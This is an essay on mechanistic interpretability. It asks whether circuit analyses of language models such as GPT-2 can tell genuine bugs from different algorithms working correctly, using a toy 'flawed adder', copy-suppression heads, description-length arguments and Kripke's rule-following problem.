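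This test was harsher than the ones researchers had used to find the circuits, because the replacement sentence could have a different object and place. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argued that this was fair, since the explanation of the Mary-and-John circuit doesn't depend on either. With replacements that kept the same object and place, the average divergence fell to 0.59, but the largest was still 8.83. In all ten of the worst cases they listed under those conditions, the circuit repeated the giver's name.

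GPT-2 was right and the circuit was wrong in all of those cases, whereas Zhang and colleagues were looking for the reverse. A search for large divergences is unlikely to find many sentences where only the model is wrong, because correcting a narrow error hardly changes the probabilities.

Measuring a high percentile of the divergence between circuit and model, instead of the single worst case, can still miss the model's errors. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many samples are needed to put a reliable limit on a given percentile. For example, about 1,050 samples are enough to be 95% sure of a limit on the 99th percentile. But that limit allows any amount of divergence on the remaining 1% of inputs, and GPT-2 makes errors on only 0.88%.

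*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search for circuits whose output provably stays within a chosen tolerance of the model's for every input in a continuous region around a set of examples. Like Ladner and Althoff's limits, this guarantee covers errors as well as correct answers, but the tolerance has to be small to ensure that the circuit reproduces the model's errors. If each logit can differ by up to 0.5, the difference between two logits can change by up to 1, so the circuit could still answer correctly where the model's wrong answer leads the correct one by less than 1.

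### Matching answers and matching mechanisms

According to Zhang and colleagues, an explanation of a model's behaviour must reproduce the model's errors, but reproducing them is not enough to show that the explanation is correct. If a circuit answers correctly where the model is wrong, it has left out or altered something that determined the model's answer. A circuit meant only to explain how the model succeeds doesn't need to pass this test.

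Reproducing a model's errors isn't sufficient to identify its mechanism, because different mechanisms can give the same right and wrong answers, as the two possible versions of the flawed adder do. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a related problem in language models copying a sequence. Repeated searches returned circuits with different edges that seemed to do the same computation, so even a circuit that passes every behavioural test may be one of many equally good candidates.

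*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that agreement on a single input is very weak evidence that a circuit and a model compute the same function. Adding edges can bring a circuit closer to the model's overall function while moving its answer on one input further from the model's. This is a good reason not to accept or reject a circuit because of a single error, but it is a weaker objection to a rate measured over 884 errors, especially when nearly all of the circuit's disagreements with the model favour the right name.

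*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up by the same team, argues that ablation changes the conditions in which a circuit's remaining parts operate, which may make the test unfair. The team compared pairs of equally large circuits to see which reproduced more of the model's answers, including its mistakes, on new prompts. (For the task with spans of years, they checked only whether the answer was a valid later year.) They then checked which circuit had the better faithfulness score, using KL divergence. Among circuits that automated methods had found in trained language models, the worse circuit had the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The loss in agreement with the model was usually small with resample ablation, averaging between 0.9 and 2 percentage points.

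To find out why, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits that the score ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts. Restoring some of the signals that ablation had replaced, without changing either circuit, reversed the wrong preference in 96 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of replaced connections was enough. They could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, which made a reversal easier to find, but each reversal also had to hold on new prompts.

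The follow-up provides little evidence about GPT-2's errors on the Mary-and-John sentences because it combines correct answers and errors in one agreement rate and uses only 100 test prompts per task. At GPT-2's usual error rate, those 100 prompts would include about one error. Its measure of agreement also relies on resample ablation, so it is subject to the distortion it is meant to reveal.

Changing only the ablation raised the manual circuit's error agreement from 15.2% to 40.6%, so some of the errors it failed to reproduce may depend on signals that mean ablation removes rather than on a computation that belongs in the circuit. Restoring the object information might add a missing part of the mechanism, or it might give the existing parts their normal input. Geng and colleagues say that isolating a circuit without distorting its surroundings is still an open problem.

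## Can we point to the component that is at fault?

Researchers can often find a component whose activity determines whether a model's answer is right or wrong. Calling that component faulty also requires a claim about what it should have done. For example, in most of the GPT-2 errors that Zhang and colleagues traced, the same Name Movers that normally copy the right name produced the wrong one from altered input. Other studies describe parts of a model as faulty, failing or negative, but on differing grounds.

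### Sound and faulty mechanisms for closing brackets

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, separate sound components from faulty ones more explicitly than most papers do. They studied seven language models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights. Each model had to finish a line of Python code such as "print(str(str(123", which needs three closing brackets. The models have a single token for each number of closing brackets from one to four, so they only had to choose among four tokens. All seven models were always right when the line needed one or two brackets. Most did badly when it needed three or four, and the four GPT-2 models were always wrong when it needed four.

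Rai and colleagues took the attention heads and neurons (the individual units of an MLP) that write directly to the output at the end of the line, and scored each one as if it were the whole model. They converted its contribution into logits and checked whether the right bracket token scored at least as high as the other three. They did this on 350 prompts for each number of brackets, which gave every component four accuracy figures. A component counts as implementing a sound mechanism if at least two of its four figures are 70% or higher. The rest count as unreliable, and their mechanisms as faulty.

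Very few components pass this test. In CodeLlama, a 7-billion-weight model trained on code, seven of the 1,024 attention heads pass. Another 27 reach 70% accuracy for just one number of brackets. The best head is almost 100% accurate for all four numbers of brackets, higher than its model's average of 96%. In GPT-2 small, one of the 144 heads passes.

Even useful components tend to raise the logits of wrong tokens along with the right one. One CodeLlama neuron raises both the three-bracket and the four-bracket token when four is correct. Since the model adds up these contributions, the unreliable components can outweigh the reliable ones. Suppose two reliable heads each add 2 to the right token's logit, while three other heads each add 1.5 to the same wrong token. The wrong token gets 4.5 and the right token gets 4, so the model predicts the wrong one. Multiplying the reliable heads' output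 by 1.5 raises the right token's total to 6, and the model then predicts it.

Rai and colleagues propose a repair called RASTEER, which ranks heads by how many different bracket counts they handle and how reliably they promote the right token, then multiplies the output of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. They also tried it on arithmetic, and checked that the bracket changes didn't harm performance on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

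| Model and task | Heads amplified | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, three or four brackets | 10 | 0% | about 100% |
| Llama 2, HumanEval | 20 | 11.58% | 17.07% |
| CodeLlama, HumanEval | 20 | 30.48% | 29.87% |
| Pythia, multiplication | 30 | 14.41% | 34.66% |
| GPT-2 XL, addition | 30 | 0% | 0% |

With 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100% on brackets, except GPT-2 small on lines that needed four.

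These gains are strong evidence that the models already had components capable of producing the right answer, but weaker evidence that any other component was faulty. RASTEER leaves the other components unchanged, and amplifying the sound heads would work just as well if their only problem was being too weak.

We also can't tell whether a head is faulty from the effect of amplifying it. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying the ten top-ranked heads raised accuracy on four brackets to about 100%. Amplifying five more heads, which a separate circuit analysis had identified as important to the task, cut it to 4%. Those five heads do useful work earlier in the computation, and amplifying them disrupted it.

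In this study, a component is "faulty" if, taken alone, it doesn't reliably favour the token labelled correct, so the judgement depends on the label. If the evaluators wanted the last bracket left open because the next line of code closes it, the right token would have one bracket fewer, and CodeLlama's best head would be wrong on nearly every prompt without any change to its weights. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that treating contributions as a simple sum may overlook mechanisms that suppress noise. A head with that role could easily look unreliable by this measure.

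### Arithmetic from many rough rules

In arithmetic, right and wrong answers may come from the same components. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96. In the circuit's later layers, only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were needed for good performance.

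Many of these neurons follow a rough rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is in a certain range. No single rule yields 158, but together they can raise its logit above that of any other number. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind and called the collection a "bag of heuristics". Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

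The neuron for results between 150 and 180 supports 157 and 159 as well as 158. It therefore promotes wrong answers even when the model is right, and the model's final answer depends on the other neurons. To find out why the neurons' total support sometimes favours a wrong number, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the failures than to the successes, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that too few rules applied to the failures. However, those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer on the failures.

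That is a modest result from a small sample, and it concerns only support for the right answer, so it can't explain why 148, say, beat 158 on a particular prompt. The researchers also located the circuit using only prompts that the model got right, so they could have missed a part that is active only during errors. But nothing they found suggests a separate faulty part that someone could remove to make the arithmetic reliable, and removing the neurons behind the wrong answers would also remove those behind the right ones.

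Nikankin and colleagues did consider that individual neurons might have gaps. For example, a neuron might be active for most even first numbers but inactive for 226. This could be a small defect in the neuron, but it could equally mean that the category "even first number" doesn't quite describe what the neuron responds to. The researchers defined the categories themselves and recognise that they reflect human ideas about arithmetic. A neuron also needed to match a category only a little over 60% of the time to count as an example of it.

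### A working check that passes wrong sums

A model can also go wrong when each part that researchers have identified works correctly. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) asked four small language models to judge whether worked solutions to short word problems were valid. When a solution contradicted itself, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples," the models' average accuracy ranged from about 60% to 99%. All four had great difficulty when the same wrong number appeared twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy dropped from about 60% to 12%.

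Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to what they call consistency heads in the lower and middle layers. These heads attend strongly from the digits of the final answer to the digits of the equation's result when the two match. The researchers took a solution with the same wrong number in both places and replaced the activity of six consistency heads with their activity on a solution that contradicted itself. This changed the model's verdict in many cases.

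The same models always gave the right result when they had to complete the equation themselves. But they do most of that calculation in higher layers, after the middle layers have already compared the two numbers. Bertolazzi and colleagues added the activity from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where the right sum is available, back into layer 1. Accuracy on the repeated wrong numbers rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on the solutions that contradicted themselves.

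It would be odd to blame the consistency heads, since 16 does match 16, or the layers that do the addition, since they get it right. The model errs because the comparison comes before the sum is ready. Suppose the flawed adder prints every answer twice and a second device compares the printouts. For 3 + 9, the device would find 11 on both and pass them. An engineer who installed it to catch printing errors would say it was working perfectly, even though it would be useless for catching wrong sums. The prompt asks whether the solution is valid, which is a good reason to call the model's verdict wrong, but not to assign the job of checking sums to any particular head.

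### The head that lowers the right name

The hardest case is the pair of heads in GPT-2 small that lower the right name's logit on the Mary-and-John sentences. Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Movers. They are head 7 in layer 10 (10.7) and head 10 in layer 11 (11.10). They usually lower the logit too little to change the answer, but someone who had seen only those sentences could reasonably take both heads for defects.

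McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary text instead, using an open reconstruction of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They concluded that the head mainly does one thing, in three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
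3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes room for "war".

They tested this account both on the head's weights and on real text.

| Test of head 10.7 | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens that are among the ten it lowers most when it attends to them | 84.70% of the vocabulary |
| Predicted tokens whose own earlier appearance would attract its attention most | 95.72% of the vocabulary |
| Sampled cases, from among those where it helped most, that fit the three steps | 80% |
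| Share of its effect on the output that survives when only copy suppression is kept | 76.9% |

The last figure compares output probabilities by KL divergence, so it counts the head's harmful effects as well as its helpful ones.

On this account, the head does the same thing to "Mary" as it does to "love". The Name Movers predict a name that is already in the sentence, and the head lowers that prediction. Repeating the word happens to be right in one sentence and wrong in the other.

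Head 10.7 lowers GPT-2's average loss on web text, but McDougall and colleagues found almost as many tokens where it raised the loss as where it lowered it. Nearly all the heads in the last three layers also directly raise the loss on more than a quarter of tokens, and a couple of late heads do so on most tokens while still lowering it on average.

The loss function explains how this is possible. Suppose a head lowers the probability of a right answer from 90% to 85%, which raises the loss by about 0.06. On another input, the model is confidently wrong, and the head lowers the probability of the wrong token, which raises that of the right one from 5% to 10%. The loss falls by about 0.69, enough to offset twelve cases of the first kind. Head 10.7 does reduce the model's overconfidence, whereas most heads increase it. McDougall and colleagues caution that this may be a side effect, and that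 the reason a head formed during training can differ from the main way it helps the finished model.

The same heads can help when the prompt contains a false statement. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 did the most to favour the true answer, by lowering the score of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple".

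Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*. When they multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by ten, the number of true answers in 10,000 prompts rose from 412 to 5,274. They then ran a new test, putting the true statement in the prompt so that copying would give the right answer, and strengthened the heads in the same way. Accuracy fell to below 90% when they multiplied the attention by five and below 70% at ten. The heads evidently suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true.

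| Text | Word that the heads lower | Effect on the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| "…John gave an apple to" | Mary | Harmful |
| "All's fair in love and" | love | Helpful |
| "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" | Google | Helpful |
| "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by" | Apple | Harmful |

Even the third row depends on which answer is labeled correct. The full prompt begins with "Redefine", so one could argue that the user wants "Google", which would make the heads harmful there too.

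Copy suppression also makes it harder to locate faults by switching parts off. When researchers ablate the Name Movers, nothing predicts "Mary" as strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. The model's performance therefore falls less than it would from the loss of the Name Movers alone. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this compensation to the two negative heads. Measuring the Name Movers' importance only by ablating them would underestimate it.

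### Causing an error, doing harm on average and malfunctioning

"This component is at fault" can mean that it caused a particular task error, that it does more harm than good over some set of inputs, or that it is malfunctioning. A component can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. In the version of the flawed adder where one component holds the second digit and stores 9 as 8, that component causes all ten errors, but the machine depends on it.

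| Claim | Evidence it needs | The adder's second-digit component | Head 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It caused this error | Changing its activity on that input restores the right answer | True: setting it to 9 turns 3 + 9 = 11 into 12 | Needs testing one error at a time |
| It is harmful on average | Removing it improves a stated score over stated inputs | False: with zero ablation, only 10 sums of 100 are right | True for the logit difference on Mary-and-John sentences, false for the loss on web text |
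| It is malfunctioning | A standard for what it should do, and a departure from it | True if it should store the digit as entered, false if a 9 should count as 8 | False if it should suppress copying, true if it should always favour the right answer |

Evidence that a component caused an error comes from intervening on that component for the input where the error occurred. Such evidence can be very good, but it rarely singles out one component. In the bracket example where the wrong token won by 4.5 to 4, removing any one of the three heads supporting the wrong token would correct the answer, and so would multiplying the output of either of the two heads supporting the right one by 1.5. Any of the five heads could therefore be identified as the place to fix the error, including the two that already supported the right answer.

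Being able to predict an error from a model's internal activity is even weaker evidence. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial maths problems and could sometimes tell from a model's internal states that it would make a mistake, before it had written any of its answer. This is useful for giving a warning, but an internal state can predict a mistake without causing it.

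Whether a component does harm on average depends on the inputs and the score used. Both matter for head 10.7, because copying a name is the right way to complete the Mary-and-John sentences, and the logit difference doesn't measure any benefit from caution. Web text is the more natural choice for judging the head's contribution to GPT-2, since GPT-2 learned to predict that kind of text. Someone who used GPT-2 only to complete sentences about gifts would still have good reason to weaken the head, without having to believe it was broken.

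The effects of interventions aren't enough to show that a component is malfunctioning, because the same effects are compatible with different views of what the component is for. Rai and colleagues judge every head by the correct bracket. Bertolazzi and colleagues judge the whole model by the validity of its solution, and describe what the heads do without calling them broken. Nobody specified a purpose for the GPT-2 head that McDougall and colleagues studied, so they inferred its role from its usual behaviour. They can then say when the head departs from that role, but a departure could also be evidence that their description of the role is wrong.

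Head 10.7 does depart from its description. The tokens it suppresses least are mostly common words such as "of", "the" and "that". If it is meant to suppress every token that is about to be repeated, it fails on some of the most frequent words in English. But one "the" hardly makes another more likely, so earlier layers may not copy it, which would leave the head nothing to suppress. In that case, the description was too broad and the head is working normally.

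## Can any of these measures tell a bug from a different algorithm working correctly?

None of them can unless someone first decides what the network is supposed to do. Nobody had decided this for GPT-2's copy-suppressing head, so it was hard to say whether the head ever malfunctioned. The flawed adder has the same problem, even though it is small enough to inspect completely.

### One machine, two descriptions

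Under explanation B, the machine adds but reads a second 9 as 8. Under a new explanation, D, the machine correctly computes a + min(b, 8), where a and b are the first and second digits and min(b, 8) is the smaller of b and 8. Its makers would want this function for the score-keeping game, in which a second 9 counts as 8.

The argument that no measure can choose between B and D has three premises:

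1. Each measure takes in only the network, a set of inputs, a score or labels, and the explanation.
2. B and D describe the same internal steps and the same outputs, so they get the same score.
3. B and D disagree about which outputs are mistakes. Under B there are ten, and under D there are none.

If all three are true, the score can't settle whether the ten answers are mistakes.

B and D tie on these measures, none of which uses the word "misreads." Causal scrubbing allows the same swaps under both, between second digits of 8 and 9, so D scores 100%, as B did. A proof based on either would use the same weights and certify the same bound. Both also match all 100 of the machine's answers.

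Taking the smaller of two numbers may well be a different process from misreading a digit. One machine might compare b with 8 and pass on the smaller, while another looks b up in a table whose last entry is 8. Researchers can open the machine to find out which it does, but either mechanism could be a bug or intended. The last entry in the table might be a typing error or the rule of the game, and the comparison might be the rule of the game or a leftover from an older machine that only handled digits up to 8. A more detailed account of the mechanism only makes B and D more detailed.

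For prediction, the disagreement is only about words. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about physical theories that agree on every possible observation, since people can use either one to make predictions. But the disagreement matters for repair, because an owner who believes B will change the stored 8 to a 9, and if D is true, that change breaks a machine that was working correctly.

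### Changing the labels

Labels supply a standard of correctness, but relabelling the inputs for the score-keeping game removes all ten errors and changes several of the scores without changing the network.

| Result | Labels are a + b | Labels are a + min(b, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Highest accuracy a proof can certify | 90% | 100% |
| Loss recovered by A (it adds) | about 112% | about 89% |
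| Loss recovered by B or D | 100% | 100% |
| Error agreement of B or D | 100% | undefined, as there are no errors |

These figures again use each explanation's own answers as the scrubbed output. Under the new labels, A has a loss of 0.10 and the machine has a loss of 0. The randomized loss is about 0.931, so A recovers (0.10 − 0.931) / (0 − 0.931), or about 89%.

B and D tie in both columns. Evaluators who label the inputs with ordinary sums have already decided that the machine is supposed to add. That may be a good decision, and the scores then show how far the machine falls short of that standard. But the evaluators could have chosen the standard without looking at the network.

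Measures that don't use labels have the opposite problem. KL divergence from the model and agreement with its answers both use the model's outputs as the target, so neither can count those outputs as errors.

### A right answer that gets overwritten

Evidence from inside the network can seem more promising. In the version of the machine that reads the 9 correctly and subtracts 1 in a separate part, an investigator could find the right sum, 12, partway through the calculation of 3 + 9. They would probably conclude that the machine had computed the right answer and a faulty part had then changed it.

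The discovery would be well worth making because it would show that the machine contains a working adder, and that removing one part would correct ten sums without changing the other 90. It would also rule out the version that stores 9 as 8. But it wouldn't show whether the subtracting part is a bug or part of a different algorithm working correctly. In the score-keeping game, adding first and then subtracting a point is a sensible way to apply the limit. A shop till similarly adds up the prices and then subtracts a discount.

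In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) printed six pictures of 900 dots each, using a program that drew black and white bars and then added random noise. Anyone who looked inside the program would have found perfect bars that a later step corrupted. Yet the program was working as intended, because the pictures were supposed to be noisy.

Looking at smaller parts doesn't help either, as another of Dennett's examples shows. In John Conway's Game of Life, every cell of a grid always switches on or off according to one rule about its neighbours, so anyone who applies the rule can predict every cell perfectly. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer that plays chess, and stray debris can drift in and break it. The cells follow the rule exactly both before and after the collision, so only someone who treats the arrangement as a computer has any reason to call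 it broken. Similarly, the multiplications and additions in a neural network proceed in the same way whether the answer is right or wrong.

The post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of knowledge about a system. Black-box knowledge covers what the system does on every input, and white-box knowledge covers its algorithm. Structured white-box knowledge adds a tag for each module, such as "beliefs" or "preferences". Swapping those two tags would not change the algorithm. According to the post, people should have reasons for the tags they choose, and the real challenge is finding those reasons.

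A complete mechanistic explanation of the adder would be white-box knowledge in this sense. "Misreads the 9" and "applies the limit" are two labels for the same component.

### Counting the bits

The best reply to the argument is compression, because it doesn't seem to need an outside standard. The proposal is to find the shortest complete description of the machine's answers, then call the rule in that description the algorithm and the rest the error.

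Sending one of Dennett's pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots depart from the bars, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one.

For the adder, the equivalent of the dot-by-dot description is a table of all 100 answers. If each can be any whole number from 0 to 18, the table takes 100 × log₂ 19, or about 425 bits. A shorter description says that the machine adds and then lists the ten exceptions, which takes two kinds of information:

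- **Which inputs:** There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose 10 inputs out of 100. Picking out one of them takes log₂(17.3 trillion), or about 44 bits.
- **Which answers:** Each wrong answer is one of the 18 numbers other than the true sum. Specifying ten of them takes 10 × log₂ 18, or about 42 bits.

The list therefore takes about 86 bits, assuming the recipient already knows that there are ten exceptions. A rule that includes the misreading gives a shorter description if its extra clause takes fewer than 86 bits. At 8 bits per character, "a+b" takes 24 bits and "a+min(b,8)" takes 80, so the clause adds 56.

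| Description of the 100 answers | Bits for the rule | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of every answer | 0 | 425 | 425 |
| a+b, with ten exceptions listed | 24 | 86 | 110 |
| a+min(b,8) | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Suppose that another machine also gets ten sums wrong, but on scattered inputs and with arbitrary answers. There are far more ways to do this than there are short clauses, so for nearly all such machines no clause will be shorter than a list of the errors. The shortest description is then "a+b" with ten exceptions. We could therefore use compression to identify adding as the algorithm and the exceptions as errors, even if nobody had supplied any correct sums.

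Compression can therefore separate patterned errors from patternless ones without labels, which the other measures cannot do. But it counts a systematic bug as part of the algorithm, which is the opposite of what someone debugging the machine needs. An engineer who wanted an adder would find the misread 9 the easiest fault to recognize and repair, because one wrong entry explains all ten failures.

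The proposal can also count correct behaviour as an error, because the rules people want can be patternless. A shop might set special prices for ten combinations of goods that follow no formula. A till that charged those prices correctly would need a list of exceptions that no general rule could shorten, and compression would count the special prices as errors.

Description length does not separate B from D, because it depends on the notation. "a+min(b,8)" is shorter than most ways of writing "add, but replace a second 9 with 8", but the second description would be shorter in a language with a short command for replacing digits and none for taking the smaller number. Someone who believes B can also use the shorter formula, by saying that the machine is supposed to compute a + b but actually computes a + min(b, 8).

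### Where the pattern stops and the noise starts

Dennett didn't expect compression to settle what counts as noise. People sometimes want every exception listed, sometimes want to know only how much noise there is, and sometimes ignore the noise altogether. For the flawed adder, the first option is explanation A with a list of ten exceptions, the second is explanation C, and the third is explanation A alone.

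In one of Dennett's examples, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for a lot of errors. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown makes fewer errors but has to do more work for each bet. Both get rich. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, and Jones replies that his bets make money. Dennett thought there might be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong. The choice depends on practical matters such as how dangerous errors are and how much effort people can put in.

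Explanation A is like Jones's pattern and B is like Brown's. B is better on length alone, because its extra clause adds 56 bits and saves 86. But someone checking a bill in their head might reasonably keep using A.

An output that looks like an error can also be correct, given its purpose. Dennett included a sentence full of wrong vowels in an article to illustrate the work of a copy editor, who would normally correct them. These misspellings had to stay because they were the example. A measure of how far the sentence departed from English spelling would have been the same whether the misspellings were deliberate or accidental.

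Algorithmic statistics is a mathematical theory that tries to make this distinction more strictly. In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi describe data in two parts, a model that captures the regularities and a second part that identifies the actual data among the possibilities the model allows. They measure description length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They accept that people can divide the same data in many ways. In a painting, the information that matters could be the image, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on what interests the viewer.

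One way to force a choice is to take the simplest model among those whose two-part description is as short as the shortest single program for the data. This model is the minimal sufficient statistic. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes it as dividing the information in the data into relevant structure and remaining randomness.

For the machine with scattered errors, a suitable model is "any table that differs from addition in ten places", and the second part uses 86 bits to specify the table. That model isn't good enough for the flawed adder, because the total of 110 bits is well above 80. A better model is "addition with one second digit misread". It allows 90 machines, since any of ten digits could be read as any of nine others, and specifying this one takes only about 6.5 bits. The particular digits, 9 and 8, might then count as random detail, but misreading a digit would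 still be part of the structure.

These calculations only illustrate the theory. The choice of programming language can change Kolmogorov complexity by up to a constant, which could easily be larger than any difference between descriptions of a 100-entry table. There is also no general method for computing the minimal sufficient statistic from the data.

*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that the structure function has no bend for real data. The function relates the complexity of a model to how closely it can fit the data, so a bend could mark where structure gives way to noise. The paper argues that the function is flat for any data that carries little information about which programs eventually stop running, and that all data in the physical world is of this kind.

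*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a different criterion: how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as an instance of a pattern. If the system fits the pattern well, a short program can interpret it that way. By this test, the flawed adder would be a perfect instance of a + min(b, 8) and a fairly good instance of a + b. This describes the machine accurately, but the owner still has to decide which function was wanted.

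### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a closely related result about inferring people's goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they asked whether an observer who knew everything a person would do could work out what the person wanted. They described the person's behaviour as a policy, which gives an action for every situation. They explained a policy by pairing a reward function, which measures how much the person values each action in each situation, with a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases.

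Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces the policy anyway. The usual remedy would be Occam's razor, which here means preferring the pair with the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that three absurd pairs always come close to being the shortest:

| What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
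| Nothing | Follows the policy regardless of value |
| Exactly the actions in the policy | Takes the action with the highest value |
| Everything except the actions in the policy | Takes the action with the lowest value |

Applying a planner to its reward function yields the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs can't be much more complex than the policy either, because a few extra instructions are enough to build any of them from it.

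Any account of a person's aims and biases, including a sensible one, can be reversed without changing the behaviour it predicts. The reversed account gives the person the opposite aims and has them choose as if trying to defeat those aims. Its program is about as long as the original's, so Occam's razor gives little reason to prefer a set of aims to its exact opposite.

The theorem is about goals and irrationality, but its main steps also apply to algorithms and bugs. The intended function takes the place of the reward function, and the planner becomes a fault that turns the intended function into what the machine actually does. All four of these pairs give the flawed adder's 100 answers:

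| Intended function | Fault |
|---|---|
| a + b | Reads a second 9 as 8 |
| a + min(b, 8) | None |
| 0 for every input | Replaces every answer with a + min(b, 8) |
| 100 − a − min(b, 8) | Subtracts every answer from 100 |

Any behaviour can be explained by pairing any intended function with a suitable fault. In one such pair, there is no fault and the machine does exactly what was intended. The description of this pair is always close to the shortest, because it adds almost nothing to the shortest description of the behaviour. So simplicity alone can never provide strong grounds for calling something a bug.

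Other parts of the paper apply less well here. Some of its results concern how badly an assistant could do by pursuing the wrong goals for someone, and these have no direct counterpart when the question is only whether a machine is faulty. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, so Occam's razor would lead to the wrong answer. Their reasons are specific to people. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of human bias needs a great deal of detail. The adder's misreading needs very little. The first two pairs in the table are nearly equal in complexity, so simplicity gives no reason to choose between them.

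The theorem also assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. Someone who can inspect the machine could rule out the last pair if no component ever held 100 minus the sum. *Learning human preferences* argues that the problem remains even if the observer knows the whole algorithm. If nothing restricts the tags, someone could tag almost the entire agent as the part that selects actions and leave beliefs and preferences as channels that only pass information along. This tagging is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't require specifying where one module ends and the next begins. The example is persuasive, but the original theorem doesn't prove this claim.

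One critic objected that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events using laws and initial conditions, and absurd pairs of those are easy to invent too, such as an empty starting state and a law that lists every event in history. The critic added that a sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, in which case the absurd pairs would all be slightly longer. One of the paper's authors replied that Occam's razor does help people predict events, as physicists need to do, but that dividing behaviour into aims and biases is a separate problem, which would remain unsolved even for someone who could already predict everything.

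The critic has a point about some of the absurd pairs. Subtracting from 100 twice takes extra symbols, so a strict preference for the shortest program would remove the last row of the adder's table. It wouldn't help much with the first two rows, because neither pair contains anything unnecessary.

A commenter on *Learning human preferences* suggested that changing circumstances could make the sensible division the shorter one. When two hockey teams switch ends, each team's skills stay the same and only the goal it is attacking changes, so describing the skills and the goal separately is efficient. Similarly, if the adder had a dial that changed the limit from 8 to 7 or 6, the shortest description would treat the limit as a setting. Most people would take the dial as evidence that somebody wanted a limit, based on what they know about why people fit dials to machines.

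Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who judge each other's aims and biases must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. An engineer who found the flawed adder and called it broken would probably be right, but would be relying on a similar assumption, that people build many machines to add digits and very few to add them with the second capped at 8.

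### What a machine's answers can't show about its rule

Philosophers had already found a version of this problem in how people follow rules. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagined someone who had never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, which would make 5 the right answer. All the person's past sums fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about the person determines which one they meant.

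Kripke raised three objections to an obvious answer, that the person was disposed to say 125 all along (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022). Human dispositions are finite, but addition covers infinitely many numbers. People can be disposed to make mistakes. A disposition also determines only what someone will say, not what they ought to say.

The objection from mistakes applies to the adder, though the objection from finiteness doesn't, since anyone can test all 100 of its inputs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the example of someone who consistently answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If we infer the rule from the answers, this person is following some other rule perfectly rather than adding badly. To call the answers mistakes, we have to assume that the person meant to add, which is what the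 dispositions were supposed to establish. The flawed adder's ten answers are wrong in the same way, each one too low.

Kripke applied the argument to machines as well. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) explains that any physical computer matches its abstract design imperfectly, because it can break down. To work out which function it computes, we have to ignore the breakdowns. But we can recognize a breakdown only if we already know which function the machine computes, since otherwise it could be part of normal operation. The flawed adder computes ordinary addition if we treat the sums whose second number is 9 as breakdowns, and a + min(b, 8) if we include them. We can't tell from the machine's behaviour which to do.

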